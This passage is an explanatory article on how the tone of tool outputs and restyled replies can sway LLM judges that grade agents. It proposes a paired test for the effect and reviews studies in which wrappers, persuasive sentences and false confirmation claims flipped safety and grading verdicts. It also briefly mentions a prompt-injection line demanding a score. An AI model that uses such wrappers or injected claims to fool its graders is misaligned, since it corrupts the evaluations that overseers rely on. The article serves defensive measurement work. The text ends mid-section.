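# Tone and urgency in tool outputs as a source of Goodhart failure in LLM judges

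## How LLM judges come to read tool outputs

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade the work of another system, most often another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count overlaps with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended tasks. Much of the work that judges grade now comes from agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a program or a database. Each tool returns text to the agent, and the judge often receives that text too.

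Tool outputs can report the same facts in different tones. An error message can be worded neutrally or urgently, and a search result tentatively or confidently. If tone affects the judge's verdict, the score no longer measures only the agent's work, and anyone who uses it to select or train agents is selecting partly for the tone of their tool outputs. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

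### Verdicts and their uses

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge in its simplest form as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is any accompanying context, such as grading criteria or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict.

The verdict is usually a pass or fail, a number, or a choice of the better of two candidates. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) includes examples of the first two. In one task, judges saw a hard exam question, a model's answer and the verified answer, and decided only whether the model was right. In another, they rated sentences for toxicity on four scales, including 1 to 7 and 0 to 100. Many judges also write an explanation, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists as a separate output.

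Evaluators often convert one form of judgment into another. *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents, scores each deliverable from 0 to 10, by fixed rules or by a judge, and counts 60% as a pass. A difference of a tenth of a point can therefore change the result only when the score is close to 6. CentaurBench, one of the benchmarks that the survey *Work Agents* (2026) covers, turns pairwise choices from a panel of judges into a ranking of models.

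These verdicts are most visible in benchmark results, which people use to choose among agents. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge that misclassifies even 10 to 15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents.

Companies also use judges when they decide what to ship. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM graders. Descript now regularly runs one test suite for quality and another for regressions. Anthropic's own automated behavioral audit uses a judge on a much larger scale. One model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of the method, the audit runs 2,300 sessions per model and scores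 roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic reported the audit's result for its model Mythos 5.1 in the assessment released with the model in September 2026.

Judges' verdicts also determine what models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a judge can score each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simpler method trains a model only on the runs that pass. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had a large model attempt 3,000 web tasks, then trained a much smaller model to imitate only the 2,322 runs that a judge labelled successful. The smaller model's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 31.0% to 41.5%.

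### What the judge of an agent has in its context

A judge needs more material to grade an agent than to grade an answer. Researchers call the full record of an agent's run a trajectory; developers also call it a transcript or trace. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) writes it as (g, s₀, …, s_{T−1}, a), where g is the goal, a is the final reply, and each step s consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation. The observation is the tool output, the text the tool returned.

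Suppose an agent is asked to find out why last night's backup failed. It runs the backup tool again and gets "exit code 3, 2 of 40 files not copied". The agent looks up the code in the manual, learns that it means locked files, and finds the program that has the two files open. It then tells the user that 38 files are safe and explains how to copy the other two. Now suppose the tool had returned the same facts as "EXIT CODE 3!! 2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!!", and the agent's thoughts, later tool calls and reply had stayed word for word the same. The judge should give both versions the same score because the agent's work is identical.

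(A real agent might have reacted to the capitals and done something different, which is why the example holds the rest of the run fixed. There are also tasks where the tone of a message bears on what the agent ought to do. This is not one of them.)

A judge of this run could have the following in its context:

| Item | In the backup example | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions | Did the agent find the cause and report it accurately? | Whoever runs the judge |
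| Task | Find out why the backup failed | The user |
| Reference answer or hints, if any | A good reply explains the two missing files | The designer of the test |
| The agent's reasoning | "I should look up exit code 3" | The agent |
| Tool calls | Run the backup; open the manual | The agent |
| Tool outputs | "exit code 3, 2 of 40 files not copied" | The programmers of the backup tool |
| Final reply | 38 files are safe, two were locked | The agent |

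Tool outputs differ from the other rows in the right-hand column because neither the agent under evaluation nor the person running the evaluation chose their wording. The wording comes from a programmer or a web page's author or, in tests with simulated tools such as Anthropic's audit, from the model simulating them.

Real judges differ in how much of this list they receive. The one in Lù and Reddy's pipeline received a role prompt, the goal, the agent's actions with the web address and reasoning for each, the first and last screenshots, and an accessibility tree (a text outline) of the final page. It also received a hint about what success would look like. Page text from the middle of the run could reach that judge mainly through the agent's reasoning. The judge in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, receives much more information. It grades one step at a time, and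 for each step it gets the same trajectory information the agent had, including the available tools.

How much of a run a judge needs to see depends on the question. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests whether judges of web agents can tell if an agent reached its goal, took unnecessary actions with possible side effects, or went round in circles. The last page of a run can be enough to answer the first question, but it gives little evidence about the other two.

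### Why the judge needs the tool outputs

An agent's reply alone cannot confirm its claims about what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

Mohammadi gives what amounts to a small proof that a judge needs more than the final reply to detect some faults. Suppose a fault is planted in a correct run by a customer-support agent without changing the final reply, for instance by issuing a refund of the right amount without the required eligibility check. A judge that receives only the goal and the reply, the pair (g, a), gets exactly the same input for the sound run and the faulty one. Its verdicts on the two must therefore follow the same distribution, however capable the model is. Telling the runs apart requires more input. In Mohammadi's test, the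 same model flagged all such faults and none of the 100 clean runs once it had every step and an instruction to check each one.

In the backup example, the claim that 38 files are safe depends on one line of tool output. Without that line, the judge can assess only whether the reply sounds plausible. Grading criteria often explicitly call for comparing the reply with tool outputs. One sample criterion in Anthropic's guide requires a support agent's reply to be based on the results of its policy lookup. For research agents, the guide recommends checking that retrieved sources support the claims.

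Ordinary code can do some of this work. A script can count the files in the backup folder, and capital letters in the tool's output won't affect the count. But such checks, as *Work Agents* notes, verify only the requirements their tests cover, and someone has to write a test for each. It is hard to write a script that judges whether the agent explained the failure clearly or gave sensible advice about it. So evaluators who want those qualities graded against the facts have a reason to show the tool's output to a language model.

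### How common this is

LLM judging is now routine, but judging whole trajectories is less so, and available counts tend to combine them. *Work Agents* tabulates 79 benchmarks for workplace agents, 36 of which use a language model or an agent as judge, alone or alongside fixed rules. Of those 36, 25 decide the result on a final answer or a delivered file. Among the rest, Odysseys has a judge assess the full trajectory against each item of a grading list, and Workspace-Bench lets its judge open the execution record along with the agent's files.

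Two benchmarks from August 2026 suggest that the use of LLM judges has spread faster than efforts to check them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes a growing reliance on LLM judges for phone-operating agents, whose runs consist of screenshots, interface outlines and actions. To measure how good these judges are, experts labeled 931 trajectories across 59 apps. *AgentJudgeBench* covers judges of tool calls and describes LLM judging as standard practice. According to the paper, the judge in a common deployment has no record of a correct run to compare against, so it must infer the right calls from the user's request and the tools' specifications.

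The best figures for agents already in use come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025. Among the 31 with deployed agents who answered the question on evaluation, 52% used a model as judge, 74% used human checking and 42% used rules. The sample is small and probably skewed towards the researchers' own networks, and the 52% does not separate judges that read trajectories from judges that read replies. In the accompanying interviews, every team with an LLM judge paired it with human review. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of production data from one business deployment, which repeatedly audited its judges against human labels on live traffic.

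### The routes by which tool text reaches a judge

The most obvious place an LLM judge encounters tool outputs is the trajectory it is evaluating. They are mixed in with the agent's reasoning and actions, and a long run can contain a lot of tool text.

Judges also run searches and programs of their own, because the record may lack the decisive evidence. For example, a log can look complete but not match the files on the disk. You et al. describe such a judge as a loop. At each step it picks an action, receives a result, and uses the result to update a running state, and it bases its verdict on the final state. Each result is a tool output that the judge reads directly, not through an agent's summary. In the 34 tool-using judges whose interfaces they coded, running code and searching were the most common kinds of tool. BankerToolBench, a finance benchmark in *Work Agents*, gives its judge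 the same tools as the agent, so that it can run code to check the formulas in a spreadsheet. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that act in the live environment where the agent worked. A judge of the backup run might likewise start the backup tool itself and read the tool's message directly, whether its wording was plain or urgent.

Some evaluation systems retrieve passages from a collection of legal documents or medical evidence before any scoring, and the judge then uses those passages as grounds for its verdict. In the backup case, the passage could be the manual's page on exit code 3. It has a different standing from a line in the agent's log, because the judge is supposed to check the agent's claims against it. But its tone still depends on who wrote it, and a manual can describe a locked file calmly or as a catastrophe.

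Finally, a judge may read tool outputs left over from earlier work. You et al. find that some judges carry stored findings directly into the next judging context, that judges which deliberate in groups receive the whole record of the discussion, and that a few draw on a pool of past failures in new cases. The same effect can occur without any of these features when an operator grades a batch of runs in one conversation, because each run, including its tool outputs, stays in context while the judge grades the next. If the backup run with the capitals comes third, the judge grades the fourth run with "2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!!" still in its context, even though the fourth run may only concern a calendar entry. *Counsel* closes off part of this route by grading every step independently, without showing the judge its earlier outputs, although tool text from earlier in the same run remains.

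## When tone is irrelevant, and how to test for its effect

The two versions of the backup run deserve the same score because the differences between them don't bear on the grading question. In real logs, though, an urgently worded line may be irrelevant or may contain the one fact that matters, so anyone testing for the effect of tone first needs a rule for when a judge should ignore tone.

### The definition

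Let F stand for all the facts in the judge's context, including what the agent did and what its tools reported. Let T be the tone of the tool outputs, C the grading criteria, and Q the true quality of the agent's work under those criteria. Tone is irrelevant when

P(Q | F, T, C) = P(Q | F, C).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Someone who already knows the facts and the criteria learns nothing more about the quality of the work from the tone of the tool outputs. Tone and quality can still be related overall, and alarmed messages may well be more common in bad runs. The equation requires only that the facts account for the relationship.

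When tone is irrelevant to the work's quality, the judge should satisfy J(x, C) = J(x′, C), where x′ is the input x after a tone-only change. Such a change alters how a text sounds without adding a new factual claim. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this requirement. It calls a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its output stays the same when only that attribute changes. If tone is irrelevant and a tone-only change still alters the verdict, the judge shows tone contamination, because nothing in the evidence supports the difference.

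*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict, which depends on the grading criteria. Making a sentence more formal doesn't change the correct verdict if the judge is grading whether a claim fits its evidence, but it can if the judge is grading tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. Changing "2 of 40 files" to "20 of 40 files" adds one character but changes the facts, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not change them.

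A claim-adding edit also asserts something new, such as "already verified", so a critic can fairly object that it changes more than style. For this reason, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) report claim-adding and style-only edits separately in *Style Over Substance*, their study of safety judges.

### Hard cases

Suppose the backup tool's message had begun with the word CRITICAL. That sounds alarmed, but in many logging systems the level of a message is a field that the programmer picks from a short fixed list, and other software uses it to decide whom to alert. Replacing CRITICAL with INFO would change a fact, namely the severity that the tool assigned. A tone-only change would keep the level and reword the message after it. (Some programmers mark everything as critical. The judge then has an unreliable fact to deal with, which is a different problem.)

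A line such as "ten minutes left" may read as pressure, but it also contains a claim. A shortcut that the agent took may have been sensible if the deadline was real and careless if it wasn't. The judge has to decide how far to believe the line, perhaps by comparing it with the task or with timestamps, so its verdict may change for a good reason when someone inserts the line. Tone contamination would be a difference in verdict between "ten minutes left" and "TEN MINUTES LEFT!!!". The line might also make the judge less thorough, which a deadline on the agent's work doesn't justify. A test that inserts the whole line can't separate that effect from a legitimate reassessment of the shortcut.

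An agent that answers customer mail might receive a furious email as a tool output. If the criteria include calming the customer down, the anger is relevant. A breezy reply might suit a calm email but be terrible for this one, so rewriting the email in a calm tone changes the score the reply deserves. The anger is irrelevant to the criterion "refunded the correct amount". Because the same email's tone can be relevant to one criterion and irrelevant to another, a tester should compare verdicts on each criterion, not just the total.

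A confident "all checks passed" is good evidence if the tool ran the checks. Adding an exclamation mark to it changes only the tone, but inserting the sentence where no checks ran adds a false claim. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar case, although the edited text is the agent's reasoning and not a tool output. An agent that was supposed to book a trip from 30 March clicked on 31 March. The judge failed the run when the agent's written thought only mentioned the need to select the 30th, but passed it after the researchers rewrote the thought to claim that the system had confirmed the correct date. The new version sounds more confident but also contains a falsehood, so this pair doesn't show how much the confidence contributed to the changed verdict.

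Confidence is the tone that is hardest to separate from content. Chen and colleagues treat removing a hedge as changing the content, because "M reduces noise" is a stronger claim than "M may reduce noise". They first listed added hedges as harmless edits, then removed them from the list when they noticed the contradiction. By that standard, a tentative search result and a confident one often differ in more than tone. *Gaming the Judge* has the same problem with one kind of rewrite, which is meant to make the agent sound competent without adding information. In the printed example, the rewritten thought also includes the statement that the step "establishes the correct search parameters", a claim absent from the original.

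### Whether alarm is evidence

Serious faults usually come with alarming messages. Programmers tend to save capitals for messages they think people must not miss, so an engineer skimming a log is right to look at those lines first. If a serious fault is more probable when the message is alarming, a judge that responds to alarm is making a reasonable inference, and it seems wrong to call that a bias.

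Inferring severity from tone is reasonable as long as the judge lacks the facts. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates why this changes once the facts are known. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that figure, because night is only a clue to whether the sprinkler is on. In probability theory, the sprinkler is said to "screen off" the night. In the backup run, alarm is a clue to how badly the backup went, but the judge can read directly that the problem affected 2 of 40 files, which screens off the alarm.

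The alarm is also about the backup, while the judge is grading the agent. An agent can handle a serious fault well or a minor one badly, so even a reliable clue to the fault's severity may be of little help in choosing the right score.

This reply fails in two situations. The first is when whoever wrote a message knows more than the message states. Yudkowsky makes the same concession about experts, who are more likely than others to know of counterevidence. For example, the programmer of the backup tool may have often seen exit code 3 shortly before a disk failed, and conveyed this only through the capitals. Tone would then carry information about the fault that is missing from F. If that information bears on how well the agent did, for instance because a good agent would have checked the disk, the equation above is false and the tone is relevant.

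The reply also fails when the facts are in the context but the judge can't make use of them. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a reader who can follow the technical case. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to treat readers who can't. They define the usable information that X carries about Y, for an observer limited to a family V of predictive models, as

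I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V is the lowest expected prediction error (measured as negative log-likelihood) that any model in V can reach, without X in the first term and with X in the second. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information in the classical sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. A weak judge that sees "exit code 3" without a manual has a milder form of the same problem. A perfect reader could get everything the tone conveys from the facts, but the tone might still improve this judge's guesses.

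In both situations it seems better to supply the missing fact than to let the judge rely on tone, because the link between tone and severity depends on who wrote the message. A message in capitals may report a failing disk or only a missing comma. In a related result, Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the most accurate invariant predictor in the training data remains the most accurate of the invariant predictors after such incidental associations change. They leave the analyst to decide, for each use, whether a dependence is spurious. For a tester, this means choosing trajectories in which the stated facts settle the grade. Otherwise, a verdict that changes with tone may be a sensible guess under uncertainty.

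### Failures that look similar

Tool text can mislead a judge in other ways, and the fixes differ.

| Failure | What moves the verdict | In the backup run |
|---|---|---|
| Tone contamination | How the text sounds | The same facts in capitals |
| Prompt injection | An order in the text | A line in the tool output demanding a particular score |
| False claim | A statement that the judge wrongly believes | "All 40 files copied", with two missing |
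| Anchoring on an earlier score | A grade from another case | The previous run's score, still in the context |

*LocalAlign* (2026) describes prompt injection as malicious commands in untrusted data that override the trusted command. A judge can in principle resist injection by never obeying anything in a tool output, and it can guard against false claims by checking them against other evidence. Neither defense works against the alarmed tone of an error message, because the tone is not a command or a claim that can be checked.

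*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides the nearest evidence for anchoring. It used a judge to score a financial advice assistant and found that adding a single example of a 4-point response to the prompt shifted the scores of other, unrelated responses. An example in the instructions is not quite the same as a score left over from an earlier run, so applying this result to judges that grade in batches takes some inference. But the result does show how a grade could carry over between cases without any emotional wording.

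Real text often mixes tone with claims. For example, "URGENT: ALREADY VERIFIED" has an urgent tone and also claims that something has been verified. A tester can separate the two by writing four versions of the tool output, with and without the claim, each in a plain and an urgent tone. The two versions that contain the claim then differ only in tone.

### The paired test

Comparing old scores for runs with alarmed and calm tool outputs can't establish whether tone affected the judge. Alarmed outputs come disproportionately from runs in which something broke, and those runs may have gone worse. Equal scores wouldn't establish that the judge ignored tone, either. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor must leave certain statistical patterns in observed data, that the expected pattern depends on the causal structure, and that a predictor can show the right pattern without being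 invariant.

The better method is to make the comparison directly. The tester takes a finished trajectory, freezes the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions and its reply, and makes a second copy in which only the tone of the tool outputs differs. The judge then grades each copy in a fresh context. Any difference in the verdict comes from the rewording or from chance. (The studies that supply the parts of this test edited answers, sentences or agents' reasoning. Using it on tool outputs is an extension of their methods.)

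The second copy is hard to write because changing the tone can also change the claims. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad out scientific sentences without changing what they claimed, but it added phrases like "as is well known", which are claims themselves. In 67.4% of the first 46 edits, most annotators thought that one version overclaimed. Three revisions of the instructions didn't fix this, but using a program to check for a fixed list of forbidden phrases brought the figure down to 10.9%. Of 55 edits that only made a sentence more formal, 54 passed the annotators' check. Tone-only changes are therefore possible, but people who don't know which version is the original should confirm that the facts are the same.

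An emotional rewrite can be harder to read even if it keeps the facts intact. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) raise this problem with their own data in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where the better of two answers was better because it was clearer. A judge that turned against it after an emotional rewrite may have been reacting partly to lost clarity. To test whether judges penalise certain groups, they also added notes about the identity of the assistant that wrote an answer, and used a neutral note calling it a software engineer as a control. In typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, the identity notes changed a median of 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and the neutral note changed 4, so adding any note had about the same effect. A similar control for tone would be a third copy of the trajectory, reworded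 as much as the emotional copy but in a neutral tone.

The main result of the test is the flip rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that change when only the tested feature changes. Calculating it requires a known correct verdict for each trajectory, usually from human graders. Without one, a tester can still compare the judge's verdicts with each other, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does, but that measures how stable the verdicts are, not whether they are correct.

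A flip rate means little on its own, because judges also change their verdicts when the input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. From one run to another, the judges changed 0.13% to 9.7% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to five newer LLM judges from 2026. Those judges changed 1.8% to 9.3% of their verdicts on open-ended questions and 0.4% to 2.6% on questions with definite answers.

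This rate of change on identical input is the noise floor, and it varies by item as well as by judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used a higher temperature, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning task, although its average was far lower. A tester should therefore measure the floor on the same trajectories as the tone test rather than use a figure from elsewhere. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. More runs find more items whose verdict changes at least once, so if the tone test compares one verdict with one other, the noise floor should do the same.

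Subtracting the floor, meaning the verdict changes that occur on plain repetition, can reverse a conclusion. In Lukassen and colleagues' raw figures, the typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests. After this subtraction, it was ahead in only three. The decision models had looked robust because they almost never change a verdict by chance.

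### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 trajectories, 200 of which human graders passed and 200 of which they failed. All the numbers here are invented. The judge grades each one with plain tool outputs and again with urgent ones:

| | Urgent version: pass | Urgent version: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version: pass** | 192 | 8 |
| **Plain version: fail** | 26 | 174 |

So 26 verdicts move from fail to pass and 8 move from pass to fail. The judge's pass rate rises from 50% to 54.5%.

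The tester needs the human grades to calculate the flip rate. Say the judge was right about 360 of the plain versions, and 24 of those verdicts change. The other 10 changes correct earlier mistakes. The flip rate is 24/360, or 6.7%. When the judge grades the plain versions a second time, 9 of the 360 verdicts change, which gives a noise floor of 2.5%. The flip rate exceeds the noise floor by 4.2 percentage points.

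The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether verdicts moved in one direction more often than chance would explain. It uses only the 34 verdicts that moved. If urgency pushed the judge neither way, each was equally likely to go up or down, like a coin toss. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the formula, which is the probability of getting 8 or fewer heads in 34 tosses, doubled to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction.

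p = 2 × [(34 choose 0) + (34 choose 1) + … + (34 choose 8)] / 2³⁴ = 2 × 25,211,936 / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 0.0029

A split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would come up by chance about once in 340 tries, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the urgent wording made this judge more lenient.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, they calculated an average actual rate of 2.0%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split (here 0.0011) from p. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the example, mid-p gives 0.0019, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion, but it can when few verdicts change. In a medical study they reanalysed, 7 patients changed one way and 1 the other, and p was 0.070 by the exact test and 0.039 by mid-p.

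If the verdicts had split 17 to 17, p would have been 1, even though the wording might have made the judge's decisions more erratic. The tester can detect this by running the same test on a different pair of counts. Suppose that of the 360 initially correct verdicts, 20 changed only under the urgent wording, 5 changed only on plain repetition, and 4 changed both times. A split of 20 to 5 gives p ≈ 0.004, so the wording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

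A small p-value does not mean that an effect is large. The same counts of 26 and 8 among 4,000 trajectories would give the same p-value, but the pass rate would rise by less than half a point. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points, a threshold they admit is a judgement call. The 4.2 points in the example would not qualify. Testing many tones also makes it more likely that one will appear to have an effect by chance. If urgency had the smallest p-value of nine tones, the Holm correction, a common adjustment for this, would multiply that p-value by nine, to 0.026.

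Finally, a judge that gives every run a failing verdict has a flip rate of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore also require edits that should change the verdict. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. With each judge set to be about equally steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. For the backup run, the tester could change the tool's line to "20 of 40 files not copied" and leave the agent's claim that 38 files are safe unchanged. If the judge passes this version too, it may have kept its verdict under the capitals only because it doesn't use the line.

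## How tone changes a judge's verdicts

Researchers have run tests much like the paired test on the answers that a judge grades and the instructions that it follows. None of these tests changes a tool output, so applying their results to the backup run is an inference. In some of the tests, tone changes about one verdict in fifty, while in one it decides nearly every verdict.

### Restyled replies and safety judges

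A safety judge labels a model's reply to a harmful request as safe or unsafe. Benchmarks use these labels to measure how often a model can be persuaded to comply. Zhou and colleagues took 600 replies from a public benchmark, 300 harmful ones and 300 refusals, and placed a fixed passage, which they call a wrapper, before or after each reply, leaving the reply byte-for-byte unchanged. Six wrappers made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound dangerous.

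Eight judges labelled the replies with and without the wrappers. One was a keyword matcher, and the other seven used six language models, with GPT-4o-mini appearing twice under different grading instructions. Two of the six models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, are guard models, which are built to filter harmful content.

The study counts five wrappers as tone-only: a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, a show of careful reasoning, a moralising warning and a stern lecture about danger. The other four add a claim, for example that the material is for a university course.

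| Judge | Noise floor | Flip rate, tone-only | Flip rate, claim-adding | Worst single wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.35% | 0.45% | 1.2% |

On the two vulnerable LLM judges, tone-only wrappers flipped correct verdicts at four to five times the noise floor, and claim-adding wrappers flipped about three times as many as tone-only wrappers did. On every other judge, tone-only wrappers flipped at most 0.6% of correct verdicts.

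Putting a brief refusal before the full harmful text flipped more of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts than any other wrapper, 58 of 291 (19.9%). The same wrapper flipped only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to the university course wrapper, which hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each reply with the refusal wrapper, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate only fell to 18.2%.

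The evidence for the tone-only effect is weaker. The most effective tone-only wrapper, the reflection on ethics, flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Fourteen verdicts moved towards "safe" and five towards "unsafe", which is suggestive (p = 0.064) but not after correcting for testing nine wrappers. The comparison with plain repetition is firmer, since 14 verdicts changed under the wrapper and none of the same replies got inconsistent verdicts when the judge simply graded them again. So the wrapper did change this judge's verdicts, but it's less certain that it made the judge more lenient.

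These wrappers may also change more than the tone. In the reflection on ethics, the writer claims to have weighed the potential for harm. Chen and colleagues counted even "as is well known" as a claim, so they would presumably count this as one too. The 2.1% may therefore overstate the effect of tone alone.

The wrapper that sounds most like an alarmed error message is the moralising warning, which comes after a harmful reply and stresses how dangerous the material is. Its flip rate, which counts only new mistakes, was zero on every judge. But it did change 16 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, all from "safe" to "unsafe", and these changes were corrections because the replies were harmful. The judge may have become more accurate here only because it became more likely to call any reply unsafe. Alarm doesn't seem to push all judges the same way. A stern lecture after a refusal moved nine of Qwen-Plus's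 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", perhaps because refusals often come with lectures.

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged replies under two sets of instructions. The general set told it to grade content and not tone, and warned it about replies that begin by refusing and then supply the harmful detail. A refusal opening still flipped its verdict in 19.9% of cases. A shorter rubric told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. With that rubric, the flip rate fell to 1.7% for the refusal opening and from 4.8% to zero for the reflection on ethics.

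Telling a judge to disregard tone was evidently not enough. Asking a narrower question may have helped, although the two sets of instructions differ in several ways. The short rubric had no such benefit on refusals, where the stern lecture flipped 2.3% of verdicts under the short rubric and 0.4% under the general instructions, though this involves only a handful of replies.

Under the wrapper each handled worst, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 made no errors on replies about malware and hacking but many on replies about disinformation, where the harmful content is ordinary prose. Only 15 to 17 malware replies were available, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds for tool outputs, the tone of a web page would affect verdicts more than the tone of a line containing an exit code.

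Two people checked a sample of 145 items and found the content unchanged in all 145. They confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge and traced the other ten to wrong labels in the original benchmark. But one of the two was an author, the other saw only 40 items, and about half of the 100 flips came from the keyword matcher. The chat models were also their companies' small or mid-sized ones. The study doesn't show that restyling changes which model looks safest, because the four models that wrote the replies were too close for their ranking to be stable even without wrappers.

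### Persuasion in mathematics grading

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether rhetoric could raise judges' scores for mathematics solutions, where it has no bearing on correctness. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, and asked 14 judges to score each solution from 0 to 5. They then added a sentence that used one of seven persuasion techniques.

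The abstract reports inflation of up to 8%. In the main results, which cover four judges, the largest rise was on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, where GPT-3.5-turbo's average score for wrong solutions went from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. The starting score is arguably the bigger problem, since this judge gave wrong solutions between 3.88 and 4.40 even without any attempt at persuasion.

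Hwang and colleagues average each technique's effect only over the cases where scores rose. This makes every technique look effective, including one that usually lowered scores. The last column below instead averages all 24 changes they report, one for each combination of the four judges and six benchmarks.

| Technique | Content of the added sentence | Cases in which scores rose, of 24 | Average change, all 24 cases |
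|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the judge rated similar work highly before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | A request for fairness in return for the writer's care | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | An appeal to the judge's nature as a logical model | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | A claim that an expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praise for the judge's insight | 16 | +0.4% |
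| Majority | A claim that most people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | An admission of flaws, with a mention of hardship | 7 | −1.0% |

Flattery comes closest to a pure change of tone, and it had almost no effect. The most effective technique adds a claim that would give a judge some reason to be generous if the judge believed it. But another added claim, that of majority support, lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. The judge may have treated it as a sign of manipulation, but the experiment doesn't test that. The appeal to pity includes a true admission that the work is imperfect, so a lower score there may be good judgment.

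The experiment has no neutral control sentence like Lukassen and colleagues' note about a software engineer. This matters most for the smallest averages in the table, where it's hard to say that rhetoric had any effect.

Larger models did not reliably resist persuasion better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o-mini. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the consistency technique raised scores on one benchmark by 4.6% for the smallest model, 8.4% and 7.0% for the next two, 3.4% for the 14B and 5.1% for the 72B, with no clear trend by size. The most extreme swings, however, came from small models. Llama 3.2 1B raised its AMC scores by 53% when told of an expert's approval, and Qwen 2.5 3B lowered its own by 17% in response to an appeal to pity.

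On the 14B Qwen model, combining the consistency and identity techniques raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not against reciprocity or identity. A warning about misleading wording in GPT-4o-mini's longer instructions also gave incomplete protection. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to inflate scores further, because the judge worked the persuasive sentence into its justification.

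### Politeness and severity

A change in scores can mean that the judge has become worse at telling good work from bad, or that it has become stricter or more lenient with everything, which is a severity shift. Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* that tone mostly causes severity shifts.

The researchers had eight judge models score how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. Five models scored all 3,498 query-passage pairs, which also had human scores, and three flagship models scored 40% of them. The tone of the instructions varied across five levels of politeness, from rude to deferential, with three wordings for each level, while the passages and the scoring rubric stayed identical.

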